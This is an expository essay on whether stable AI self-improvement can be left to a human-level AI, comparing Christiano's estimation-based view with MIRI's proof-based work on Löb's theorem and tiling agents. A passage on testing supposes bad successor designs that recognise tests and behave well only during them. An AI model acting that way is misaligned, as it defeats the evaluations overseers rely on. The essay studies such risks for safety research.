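# Can Stable Self-Improvement Be Left to a Human-Level AI, and Is It a Separate Safety Problem?

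## The question and the ideas it rests on

Stable self-improvement means that an AI repeatedly modifies itself, becoming more capable each time while keeping the same goal. Suppose a company builds an AI that shares its goal of finding new drugs that work and do no harm. The AI writes a new version of itself that would do the same research 30% faster. Before it shuts itself down and lets the new version take over, it has to judge whether that version will still have the same goal or only a similar one, such as finding drugs that pass their trials.

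The AI cannot settle this by predicting everything the new version will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if a parent system could predict all of its successor's actions, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. The AI must rely on something less than a complete prediction, such as tests, an understanding of the design, or a proof about the code.

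Researchers disagree about whether this kind of judgement needs a theory of its own. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that it is ordinary decision-making under uncertainty, and that people can probably leave it to an AI that reasons as well as they do. By then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had made self-modification one of its main subjects, and its researchers thought the problem deserved separate study before such an AI exists. The question has since become practical, because AI laboratories report that AI systems do a growing share of AI development. In a preprint of June 2026, Lermen argues that automated AI research poses different risks from research by people.

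### Goals, successors and delegation

Writers on this subject usually describe an AI's goal with a utility function, a rule that assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the AI prefers. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk on why it is hard to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, begins with utility functions and later lists stable goals in self-modification as an open problem.

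An AI is rarely certain what an action will lead to, so it compares actions by their expected value: it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In the medicine case, suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying on unchanged is worth 100 and a faster successor with the same goal is worth 130. If a successor with a different goal would only waste the laboratory's time, and so be worth 0, the AI should hand over if it is more than about 77% sure that the goal survives, since 0.77 × 130 is roughly 100. If a successor with a different goal would do damage worth −1,000, the AI needs to be more than about 97% sure. The rule is the same in both cases and is easy to apply once the AI has a probability. Most of the dispute is about whether an AI could be trusted to get that probability right.

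A successor is the system that an AI becomes after modifying itself, or a new AI that it builds. Christiano also counts a version of the agent that has only made more observations. By that definition, any AI that learns faces a mild form of the question, because it must expect its later, better-informed self to act well.

A goal is stable if it persists, so a harmful goal can be as stable as a good one. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) uses the related term "reflectively stable" for a property that an AI preserves when it can choose to modify itself. If an AI has a harmful goal and is very good at passing its goals on to its successors, they will have that harmful goal too.

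Delegation means leaving an AI to keep successors on the original goal, instead of solving that problem before the AI exists. Ten years after Christiano's post, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* still treated it as an open question whether an AI's alignment must be reflectively stable before people can safely hand useful intellectual work to it.

### Uncertainty about what one could work out

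Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had the time or means to work out. For example, the trillionth decimal digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, but a reader who has not looked it up can do no better than give each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss, which no amount of thinking can resolve.

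An AI that has its successor's complete source code is in much the same position as the reader who knows the definition of pi. The code determines what the successor will do with any given input, but the AI has not worked that out. It also has ordinary uncertainty about which inputs the successor will receive.

Standard probability theory handles the logical part poorly. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit in question is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated a single digit of pi. The theory in effect assumes that everyone has already drawn every logical conclusion. Christiano and MIRI agreed that this left open questions about how a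 limited reasoner should assign probabilities, but disagreed about how much those questions matter for safety.

People want such probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that claims held at 90% turn out true about 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. A reasoner can be well calibrated and still know very little. For example, someone who gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" at every distant place in pi is well calibrated but knows nothing about any particular digit. An AI that makes millions of claims a day, a handful of them about successors, could also be well calibrated over the whole set but badly overconfident about that handful.

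Christiano closes this gap by defining a human-level reasoner as an agent whose estimates of any empirical or mathematical quantity, including the worth of a successor, are as good as ours. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "human-level AI". Many people would call a system human-level if it programmed as well as the best engineers but misjudged the systems it built, yet that system would not meet Christiano's definition.

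### Proof systems and soundness

MIRI's early work on self-modification concerned agents that act on proofs. A formal proof system consists of axioms, which are sentences accepted without proof, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check a proof line by line without understanding what the sentences mean. The usual example of a formal proof system is Peano arithmetic, a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers.

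A proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness requires true axioms as well as careful derivation. If someone adds the axiom "7 is even" to a sound system, some of its conclusions will be false even if every proof follows the rules.

Proofs seemed relevant because an AI might modify itself many times. According to the announcement of MIRI's first paper on the subject, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, if each modification carries a separate chance of catastrophe, the risk accumulates, and testing on sample problems always leaves some chance of catastrophe. A proof has no comparable failure rate per step as long as its axioms are true. According to the same announcement, the paper's content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but someone who cannot solve the simple version of the problem is in no position to solve the real one.

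An agent that hands over to a successor also needs some self-trust, the belief that the conclusions it reaches, now or later, tend to be true. Everyday self-trust is modest. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, ask only that a good reasoner expect her future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones. For an agent that acts only on proofs, self-trust is the much stronger belief that its proof system is sound. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, stops the agent from using that belief to approve a successor that relies on the same system.

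### Three claims in one argument

Christiano (2014), in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, makes three claims within a few lines, and readers easily run them together:

- **Special case.** Judging a successor is a special case of deciding under logical uncertainty, and a human-level reasoner would handle it correctly.
- **On the way.** Researchers will probably solve the problem in the course of building human-level AI.
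- **Delegation.** People can probably leave the problem to a human-level AI.

Christiano states the special-case claim as his own view and writes that it "suggests" the other two. He qualifies both of those with "probably" and puts "safely" in quotation marks in the claim about delegation. His caution is warranted, because any one of the three claims could be true while the other two are false.

If the first AI to match people at most kinds of work were a brilliant engineer but a poor judge of how unfamiliar systems behave, the special-case claim could still be true, because only better estimation would be missing, as Christiano says. But the problem would be unsolved when that AI arrived, and its makers would be unwise to let it build its successors.

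Suppose instead that stable self-modification does need a separate theory, and that mathematicians find it before anyone builds human-level AI. The problem is then solved in time, though not as a special case of another problem. Delegating self-improvement to the AI could still fail, because if its makers give it a slightly wrong goal, it will use the theory to pass that goal on intact to later versions of itself.

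Delegation could also succeed even if stable self-improvement needs a separate theory that nobody has when the first human-level AI is switched on. If the AI has the same goals as its makers and recognises that the theory is missing, it can decline to modify itself and start working on the mathematics, which human researchers would otherwise have had to do.

Soares and Fallenstein grant in a footnote that an agent with perfect reasoning under logical uncertainty would also reason well about building successors, which is close to the special-case claim. They still want someone to check the agent's reasoning about successors separately, because human reasoning is fallible and the stakes are high. Their agenda is explicitly a list of problems they consider hard to delegate safely, although they allow that early smarter-than-human systems could do part of the design work if people could trust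 the results enough. So evidence for the special-case claim would do little by itself to change their view on delegation.

### The exchange of 2013 and 2014

Christiano knew MIRI's work first-hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, and Marcello Herreshoff did the research behind *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves a successor that reasons and chooses as it does, in a pattern that can repeat indefinitely. According to the paper, they refined the work at a workshop in November 2012, in which Christiano took part, and at another in April 2013. A draft of about 20,000 words was out by early June 2013.

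On 27 October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Yudkowsky and others to discuss MIRI's priorities. MIRI's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), begins with Karnofsky admitting that he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often told one another that the institute's strategy was bad. He also admits that he did not really know what it was doing or why.

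Christiano's post followed. The surviving copy is undated, but the post must have appeared some time before 21 November 2014, when Benya Fallenstein replied in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (Fallenstein, 2014) and apologised for taking so long. Fallenstein was a researcher at MIRI and co-wrote its 2014 agenda.

Fallenstein replies to "Stable self-improvement as a research problem", but the copy of Christiano's post is titled "Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem". The two are almost certainly the same text. Fallenstein discusses the assumption that the agent can reason "as well as we are", the estimate that "tens" of changes would be enough, and the calculation that ten improvements of 30% make a system about 13 times better, all of which appear in the copy with the safety title. The index of Christiano's posts, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists only the safety title.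 The same title appears in the link that a reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, supplied two years later when endorsing Christiano's view, as reproduced by Soares (2016) in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Christiano probably renamed the post, though none of these sources confirms it.

Fallenstein conceded in reply that a first agent could plausibly make ten or twenty large improvements while overseeing its own successors, provided that it shares human values, reasons as well as people do about computers and the outside world, and has a design that its makers understand. Christiano had not mentioned the last condition. Fallenstein still doubted whether anyone could build such an agent in the time available and have good reason to believe they had succeeded.

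## The view that trusting a successor is ordinary estimation

Christiano wrote *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* partly to answer a puzzle about self-trust. As he describes it, an agent cannot formally believe that everything it believes is true, so it is unclear why the agent should welcome a successor that thinks as it does, or even value its own continued existence. Christiano replies that the agent can value a successor as it values anything else, by estimating what will happen if the successor exists.

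### The argument and a worked example

He imagines an agent A that is considering an outcome in which another agent, B, exists. His reasoning has four steps:

1. A has the same preferences as its makers, and a utility function U describes them.
2. A's estimate of the expected value of any empirical or mathematical quantity is as good as theirs.
3. The expected value of U, given that B exists, is one more quantity of this kind.
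4. A therefore will not predictably overestimate or underestimate it, and will give B the right weight when deciding what to do.

If A and B both maximise U, A should realise that B's existence will tend to be good. A only needs to estimate how good the results of B's actions will be, which it can do without foreseeing the actions themselves. Similarly, a patient choosing a surgeon can estimate the chance of recovery without being able to follow the operation.

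Suppose a good B is worth 100, a bad B is worth −2,000, and keeping the present system is worth 20. These numbers are invented. If A thinks B is good with probability p, the expected value of handing over is 100p − 2,000(1 − p), or 2,100p − 2,000. This exceeds 20 only if p is above 2,020/2,100, about 96.2%. At 95%, the expected value is −5, so A keeps the present system. At 97%, it is 37, so A hands over.

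The threshold rises when A has more to lose or less to gain, so A needs no separate rule for caution. If a good successor is worth only 25, barely more than the present system, A has to be 99.75% sure that the successor is good. Christiano concludes that an AI with calibrated beliefs and our values makes the right trade-off between reliability and efficiency "by construction", so he does not take seriously the worry that it might be careless.

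The calculation can also weigh against any self-improvement. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself has reason to fear the more capable result, for much the same reasons that people do, and will probably avoid producing it. In the example, p would then usually fall below the threshold. Salib allows that some AIs might be unable to recognise the danger. Such an AI would set p too high, and if people could see the danger, it would not meet Christiano's definition of a human-level reasoner.

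The calculation uses no axiom of self-trust, so A does not assume that its own conclusions or B's are always true. A could be right to set p at 99% even if B makes occasional mistakes. A proof about B's code would help A only by making p more accurate. Christiano therefore sees little promise in techniques for "licensing" successors unless they improve the agent's predictions.

### Trusting oneself as one trusts a wise peer

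A still has to decide how far to rely on its own estimate of p. Christiano thinks an agent should treat its own judgements much as it treats the views of wise peers. A peer's opinion is evidence, sometimes strong evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it.

Suppose A considers a design as likely to be good as bad, then finds in its records that it examined the design last week and judged it good. In the past, A has given that verdict on 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, so the record raises p from 50% to 90%. Then the design fails a test that bad designs fail 20 times as often as good ones. The odds that the design is good drop from 9:1 to 9:20, which makes p about 31%. Without last week's verdict, the failed test would have left p at about 5%. An agent with the axiom "whatever I have judged good is good" would have to ignore the test.

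Christiano uses two examples to show that this kind of trust still works when someone knows their own beliefs. The first is about the sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". Suppose he learns that he assigns X a probability of 49%. That is less than 50%, so X is true, and he starts believing it. If he had to stand by his own judgments, he would have to keep assigning 49% to a sentence he could see was true. In his terms, the discovery "screens off" the old belief, meaning that once he knows exactly what he believed, the fact that he believed it gives him no further reason to doubt X.

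He does not discuss what happens next. If "I assign" means "I assign at this moment", X becomes false as soon as he believes it, and he has to change his mind again. An agent that always knows its own current probabilities exactly cannot give X a stable probability, because any value below 50% makes X true and any value of 50% or more makes it false. Specifying a time in the sentence removes the difficulty. Someone can give 49% at noon to "at noon I assign this sentence less than 50%" and be nearly certain of it a minute later. So the peer account works well for an agent learning about its earlier self, but it does not settle what an agent should believe about its present self, which is the subject of later theorems on probabilistic self-trust.

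His other example, which involves no paradox, has him learn "I assign Y a probability of 49%; also Y", where Y is any ordinary claim, such as that it rained in Oslo this morning. He should now believe Y. A rule that told him to adopt whatever probability he found himself holding would keep him at 49%, even though he has just learned that Y is true.

Philosophers have a similar debate about Reflection, the principle that people should defer now to the opinions they expect to hold later. *Reflection and Disagreement* describes Bob, who expects to be drunk at midnight and perfectly confident in his driving. Bob is reasonable to doubt now that he will be fit to drive. People may also have reason not to defer fully if they expect to forget things they now know. The paper proposes a revised principle that allows for partial deference. A could treat a successor in the same way, discounting its opinions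 if it might have lost information or become a worse judge.

Christiano thinks people already work like this. He says they have no axiomatic self-trust, and trust themselves only as far as they have observed themselves to be trustworthy. For example, someone who often gets appointments wrong learns to check the diary. The reviewer who endorsed his view for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016 similarly argued that problems with reflection are probably "non-issues" for probabilistic reasoners who judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence humans use. Soares, replying for MIRI, agreed with most of this and added that humans "more-or-less trust themselves most of the time". He wanted to turn such intuitions into formal theory.

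Christiano says it is unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, what it knows once it has learned this, and how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence at all. He would like answers, but he thinks these questions are different from the ones MIRI was working on and need different techniques.

A track record is also harder to use when an AI doubts the judgment it would use to interpret that record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, who has strong evidence for a conclusion but may be short of oxygen and so liable to reason badly. If she repeats her reasoning and gets the same answer, she has learned little, because lack of oxygen could have spoiled both attempts. An AI that suspects itself of favouring designs similar to its own has the same difficulty. Repeating its estimate will not help much, but finding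 out how earlier successors turned out might. However, the first time it considers a successor far more capable than itself, it will have no comparable cases to examine.

### Where the probability comes from

The calculation starts from p, which is hardest to estimate when B can reason about things that A cannot follow. Tests help only to the extent that bad designs tend to fail them.

Suppose 80% of the designs A produces are good, and good designs pass a set of tests 95% of the time. If bad designs pass only 5% of the time, a pass makes A about 98.7% sure that B is good, which is enough for A to hand over to B in the example. If bad designs pass 40% of the time, a pass makes A only about 90% sure, which is too little. If bad designs can recognise the tests and behave well during them, they pass as often as good ones, and A's confidence that B is good stays at 80% however many tests B passes.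 Christiano thinks faults hidden in this way are rare, for reasons relevant to how errors add up over many changes.

In *Learning and logic*, he describes how hard it is to train an AI to make good estimates when nobody can check the answers. His example is a program that is simple to define but far too slow to run. It takes two inputs and returns 0 or 1, and the task is to find, for a given first input, a second that makes it return 1. Choosing a successor has the same form if the first input describes the situation, the second is a design, and the program returns 1 when the design turns out well.

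Researchers could train a learner on simple cases, where they can work out the answer, and then trust it on hard cases. Christiano is "somewhat skeptical" that a learner would generalise reliably to a domain where nobody can check its answers. He would be "completely unsurprised" to find that many models that do well on easy sentences behave pathologically on very hard ones. Training the learner on people's best guesses about the hard cases would only teach it to predict those guesses.

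In the same essay, Christiano sets a standard for methods of reasoning about logic that bears on the premise that A estimates as well as its makers do. If AI can match people on every task with an observable reward, it should also be possible to compute probabilities as accurate as a human's. He thought researchers could not yet meet this standard. An AI could therefore match people at everything anyone can score and still be worse at estimating p, because nobody can score the worth of an unfamiliar successor in advance.

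Christiano's own tentative proposal is to train a second learner to look for inconsistencies in the first one's probabilities. For example, it would catch an agent that is 60% sure B is good, but gives 30% to "B is good and passes the test" and 20% to "B is good and fails it", since the last two should add up to 60%. Christiano admits that there will always be more inconsistencies to find, and that he has no principled way to direct the search towards the relevant ones. Without that, he writes, "the whole thing is useless". Even if the search succeeded completely, the agent's beliefs about B could be consistent and still all be wrong.

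MIRI's work on logical induction offers some support for the idea that A could have a sensible p without running B or proving anything about it. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and keeps improving them, so that no efficient betting strategy can exploit it without limit. According to *New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of *Logical Induction*, such an algorithm learns that "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" can't both be true, often long before it can evaluate the program. But its guarantees concern what it learns eventually, over a long sequence of sentences, and A has to decide about a particular successor now.

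### Accuracy on average and accuracy about B

Christiano moves from "as good as ours" to "won't predictably over- or under-estimate", and much of the argument depends on the word "predictably". If people could see that A tended to overrate its successors, their own estimates would be better than A's, which his definition rules out. But A and its makers might share an error that none of them could predict. A's estimate would then be as good as theirs, and B could still be bad. The argument therefore gives people reason to think they would do no better by judging B themselves with the same information, but it doesn't show that B is safe.

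A good overall record would not prove that A meets the definition either. Suppose 970 of the 1,000 claims that A makes at 97% confidence turn out true, but only five of the ten about successors do. A handover that A values at 37 would then be worth −950, because the chance that B is good would be 50%, not 97%. People could not tell from the overall record that the definition excludes A. They would have to look at A's record on successors alone, and in this example each bad successor in that record means a loss of 2,000.

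A correct estimate also doesn't guarantee a good result. If p really is 97%, A will hand over to a bad successor in about three out of a hundred such decisions, even though each decision was right given what A knew.

### Choosing the best-looking of many designs

So far A has considered one successor at a time, but in practice it would probably compare many designs and choose the one with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who does this should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased (right on average). This is because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value was overestimated.

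In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the person choosing that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that covers options of unequal value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. So the chosen option is overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose overestimate is zero on average.

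Disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in true value, though more slowly than the paper first reported. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the case of three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1. The average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

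It also shrinks when the estimates share their errors. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option looks better than it is. If the errors always coincide, the chance is 50% and the winning estimate is right on average. Successors that share most of their code would probably have similar errors, so comparing them would do less harm. But if A overrates the shared code, it will overrate every successor that uses it, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

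*The optimizer's curse* (2026), written by a statistician, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of the result and not necessarily a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally noisy and there is no other reason to expect more of one option than another, the option that looks best is still the best bet. Noise matters more when some estimates are noisier than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins but have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. Anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than they would from the box marked 50. An AI choosing a successor is in a similar position, because it knows its present system much better than any of the replacements.

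Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge of how much such options are usually worth. Suppose A considers ten designs, and the present system is again worth 20. The expected worth of such designs, averaged over good and bad outcomes, varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 15. The errors in A's estimates also have a standard deviation of 15. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 33 on average, well above 20. But real differences between designs account for only half of the variance in the estimates, so A should halve each estimate, which reduces the highest to about 16. The best-looking design is in fact worth about 16 on average, so A should usually keep the system it has.

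| How A judges the best-looking of ten designs | Average estimate | Decision at that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the estimate at face value | 33 | Hand over |
| Corrects it, knowing that true worth varies by 15 | 16 | Keep the present system |
| Corrects it, but believes that true worth varies by 30 | 26 | Hand over |
| *Actual worth of the design* | *16* | |

The correction works because A selects designs by their estimates. The raw estimates are unbiased in the sense that designs truly worth 10 get estimates that average 10. After correction, "unbiased" means that designs with an estimate of 16 are truly worth 16 on average, even if A picked them because their estimates were high. Smith and Winkler call such methods "disciplined skepticism".

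The optimizer's curse is therefore not a counterexample to Christiano's argument. If A's estimate of a design's worth accounts for everything A knows, including how noisy its evaluations are and how much designs usually vary, it already corrects for the curse. But the curse does show that estimating as well as people ordinarily do would not be enough. Smith and Winkler wrote their paper because they thought even professional decision analysts did not understand the effect well. An AI that estimated successors the way those analysts estimated investments would overrate the designs it chose, and anyone who knew the theorem could predict the error.

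A also has to get the correction right, which requires probability distributions. Ben-Haim asks, "where do you get these pdf's?" As the table shows, A will usually hand over wrongly if it believes that the worth of designs varies twice as much as it does, or if it judges that variation correctly but thinks its own errors are half as large as they are. The overestimate also grows as A searches more designs. A overrates the winner by about 10 with ten designs and by about 21 with a thousand, although the winner's true worth also rises.

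A can partly protect itself without a prior. Another comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends putting the most effort into testing whether the best-looking choice is as good as it looks. If A evaluates the winner again, and the new errors are independent of the old ones, the result will average 16, because A did not choose the design for its score on the new test. But if A repeats the old evaluation, or runs a new one that relies on the same mistaken assumption about the design, it will get close to 33 again.

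## Why an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve its successor

Christiano's agent can hand over control once it is sure enough that its successor is good. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a stricter agent, which takes an action only after proving that the action will serve its goal. It therefore needs such a proof before it builds a successor. Even if the successor is a copy that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system, the agent cannot find the proof without working out for itself what the copy will do.

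When a critic doubted that such a simple model was relevant to real AI systems, Yudkowsky replied that the point was to have "a way, any way of just getting started". He knew that the formalism would not carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities, and he said he would count it as progress if someone listed five important properties the formalism lacks. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts that Stuart Armstrong soon noted that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic agents, though he did not show that such agents would approve their successors.

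### The agent and its successor

Call the proof system T, and suppose it is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. The agent takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning the action either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. For the drug company's AI, releasing a drug is safe in this sense only if the drug works and does no harm.

By reading its successor's code, the agent can prove, without predicting any particular action, that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. But to approve the successor, it has to prove that the successor will take only safe actions. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs the general principle that whatever T proves to be safe is safe.

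People who accept T's axioms would readily grant this principle, but the agent has to prove it in T because it acts only on proofs in T. It cannot instead prove each of the successor's actions safe, because it cannot predict everything a smarter successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the agent to reason about those actions only in general terms.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a milder case. A machine M builds an assistant that only searches for proofs in the system M uses. The assistant reports a proof of a sentence M must prove before acting. M still cannot act, because it has learned only that the sentence is provable. It must get the proof and check every line, although it already knows the proof will pass. M can therefore use the assistant as a tool, but a parent that has shut itself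 down cannot check its successor's proofs.

M cannot rely on itself either. It might find a short proof that a sentence is provable, but if the proof of the sentence itself is too long for any computer to write out, M still cannot act on the sentence.

### Löb's theorem

The notation □P means "T proves P". T can express this because mathematicians can code sentences and proofs as whole numbers, which turns a claim about proofs into a claim about numbers. The agent then needs the principle □P → P ("if T proves P, then P") for every sentence P of the form "this action is safe".

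Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. So T can prove this statement of confidence only for a P that it proves anyway.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false and nobody knows it. If T proved the harmless-looking statement "if the hypothesis is provable, it is true", T would also prove the hypothesis, which is false.

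The proof of the theorem uses three facts about T:

- Fact A: if T proves a sentence, T also proves that it does. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, and T can reproduce any such calculation.
- Fact B: T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q. Anyone who has the first two proofs can join them to make the third.
- Fact C: T proves that □P → □□P. This is fact A again, now as a theorem of T.

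It also uses a sentence L that T proves is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", written □L → P. The diagonal lemma, a standard result, guarantees that such a sentence exists for every P.

Now assume that T proves □P → P. T then proves each of the following lines:

1. L → (□L → P). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → P)). T proves line 1, so by fact A it proves that it does.
3. □L → □(□L → P). By fact B, a proof of L and the proof of line 1 together make a proof of □L → P.
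4. □L → (□□L → □P). This is fact B again, applied to the implication that line 3 makes provable.
5. □L → □□L. This is fact C.
6. □L → □P. If L is provable, line 5 gives the □□L that line 4 requires.
7. □L → P. This combines line 6 with the assumption that □P → P.
8. L. Line 7 is the very sentence to which L is equivalent.
9. □L. T has just proved L, so fact A applies.
10. P. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

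The derivation uses the assumption once, at line 7, and does not depend on what P means. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### What the theorem does to the agent

Suppose T proved that any action it proves safe is safe. It would then prove this for each action separately, so by Löb's theorem it would prove each action safe, including releasing a poisonous drug. An agent relying on T could then approve anything. If T is sound, it does not prove this principle, so the agent cannot approve a successor whose actions it has not predicted.

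This difficulty is the Löbian obstacle. T may well be sound, and the agent's makers may be right to believe it is, but the agent has no way to use that fact. The obstacle is no reason to think that the successor is dangerous or that T is unreliable.

The makers could try letting the agent act on a proof that a sentence is provable, as well as on a proof of the sentence itself. M could then use its assistant's reports. But Weaver gives two cases where this is not enough. M might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that each of infinitely many cases is provable, without being able to prove that all the cases hold.

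His example of the second is the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". For any particular n, a finite check proves the sentence if it is true. If it is false, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including this sentence. This argument can be carried out within the system, so the system proves that every case is provable. But it cannot prove that all the cases hold, since that would be a proof of its own consistency. Approving a successor raises the same problem, because the agent's proof has to cover every action the successor might take.

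A looser rule can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the makers define an action as acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves that it is acceptable in this same sense. T can then prove from the definition that if it proves an action acceptable, the action is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, and the agent may release the poison.

### Successors that use a weaker system

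Löb's theorem prevents T from proving its own soundness, but a stronger system can prove it. Let T₀ be T. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ do the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can then approve a successor that uses T₂:

| Agent | Proof system | Strongest successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
| Second | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
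| Third | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| Fourth | T₀ | None as strong as itself |

An agent that starts with Tₙ can have a line of at most n successors. The plan Fallenstein sketches in reply to Christiano needs only "tens" of significant improvements, and T₅₀ would allow fifty. Setting n to a million would add only a few digits to the code, so the limit is not much of an objection to such a plan.

However, the number falls faster than this suggests. When an agent leaves a decision to its later self, it relies on proofs that it has not yet seen, even if nobody has changed its code. If it does so 1,000 times a day and moves down one system each time, it will use up a million systems in less than three years.

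Starting from an infinitely numbered system still allows only finitely many handovers. Mathematicians can define a system T_ω that contains all the systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, but an agent that uses T_ω has to give its successor some particular Tₙ, and only finitely many handovers can follow. Larger infinite numbers (ordinals) have the same problem, because every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

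Each step down also gives up some mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones. For any given height, Peano arithmetic proves that the player always beats hydras of that height, but it does not prove that the player beats hydras of every height. If T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ also proves the statement for every height, so a successor that uses T₀ lacks a theorem that its parent had in T₁. Few engineering decisions are likely to depend on such theorems, but Yudkowsky did not want an agent to have to change its mathematical beliefs with each small improvement.

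### Endless sequences of equally strong systems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the sequence forever without the systems becoming weaker. In the first, the axioms of U₀ state that whatever U₁ proves is true, those of U₁ state the same about U₂, and so on.

In this simple form the systems are inconsistent. Raising every index in a U₀ proof by one turns it into a U₁ proof, and U₀ can prove that this always works. Since U₀ also proves that U₁ is sound, it proves its own soundness. By Löb's theorem, U₀ then proves everything.

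Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevent this by having the axioms of Uₙ affirm Uₙ₊₁ only if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard system of set theory. A finite calculation shows that this condition holds for any particular n, but U₀ cannot prove that it holds for every n, so it can no longer raise all the indices at once. Each agent can now approve a successor that uses the next system, and this can continue indefinitely.

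The drawback is that U₀ proves that ZF contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes. U₀ proves that it would be inconsistent again if the condition held for every n, and then that the condition fails for some n, which means ZF is inconsistent. U₀ is consistent, but if ZF is also consistent, U₀ is unsound because it proves a false statement. An agent with no deadline could then prove that a computer search for a contradiction in ZF will eventually succeed. A plan to release a cure as soon as the search succeeded would pass the agent's test, but if ZF is consistent, the cure would never be released.

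The second construction adds a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the system does not specify. A new axiom states that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a sentence, then the sentence holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that it is safe for at least κ − 1 steps. The parent and successor can use the same system because neither learns the value of κ.

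The axiom causes no contradiction. If κ is 0, it has no effect. If the ordinary whole numbers satisfy all the axioms when κ is 5, they also satisfy them when κ is 6, and so on for every later number. People outside the system can therefore take κ to be as large as they like. But the agent's guarantees cover only κ steps, and it is unclear what κ would stand for in a real agent's beliefs.

### Proving that a sentence is assertible

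Weaver instead changes what the agent has to prove. He adds to arithmetic the notion of an "assertible" sentence, one that has a perfect rational justification. The system may infer from any sentence that the sentence is assertible. If A and "if A, then B" are both assertible, then so is B. A further axiom makes the system's main axioms assertible.

The system can then go through any of its own proofs and show that each line is assertible. It therefore proves that all its theorems are assertible, which is a single general statement close to its own soundness. If M may act on any sentence that it has proved assertible, it can use its assistant's reports without fetching the proofs. It can also handle both awkward cases, "A is true or provable" and the infinitely many provable cases.

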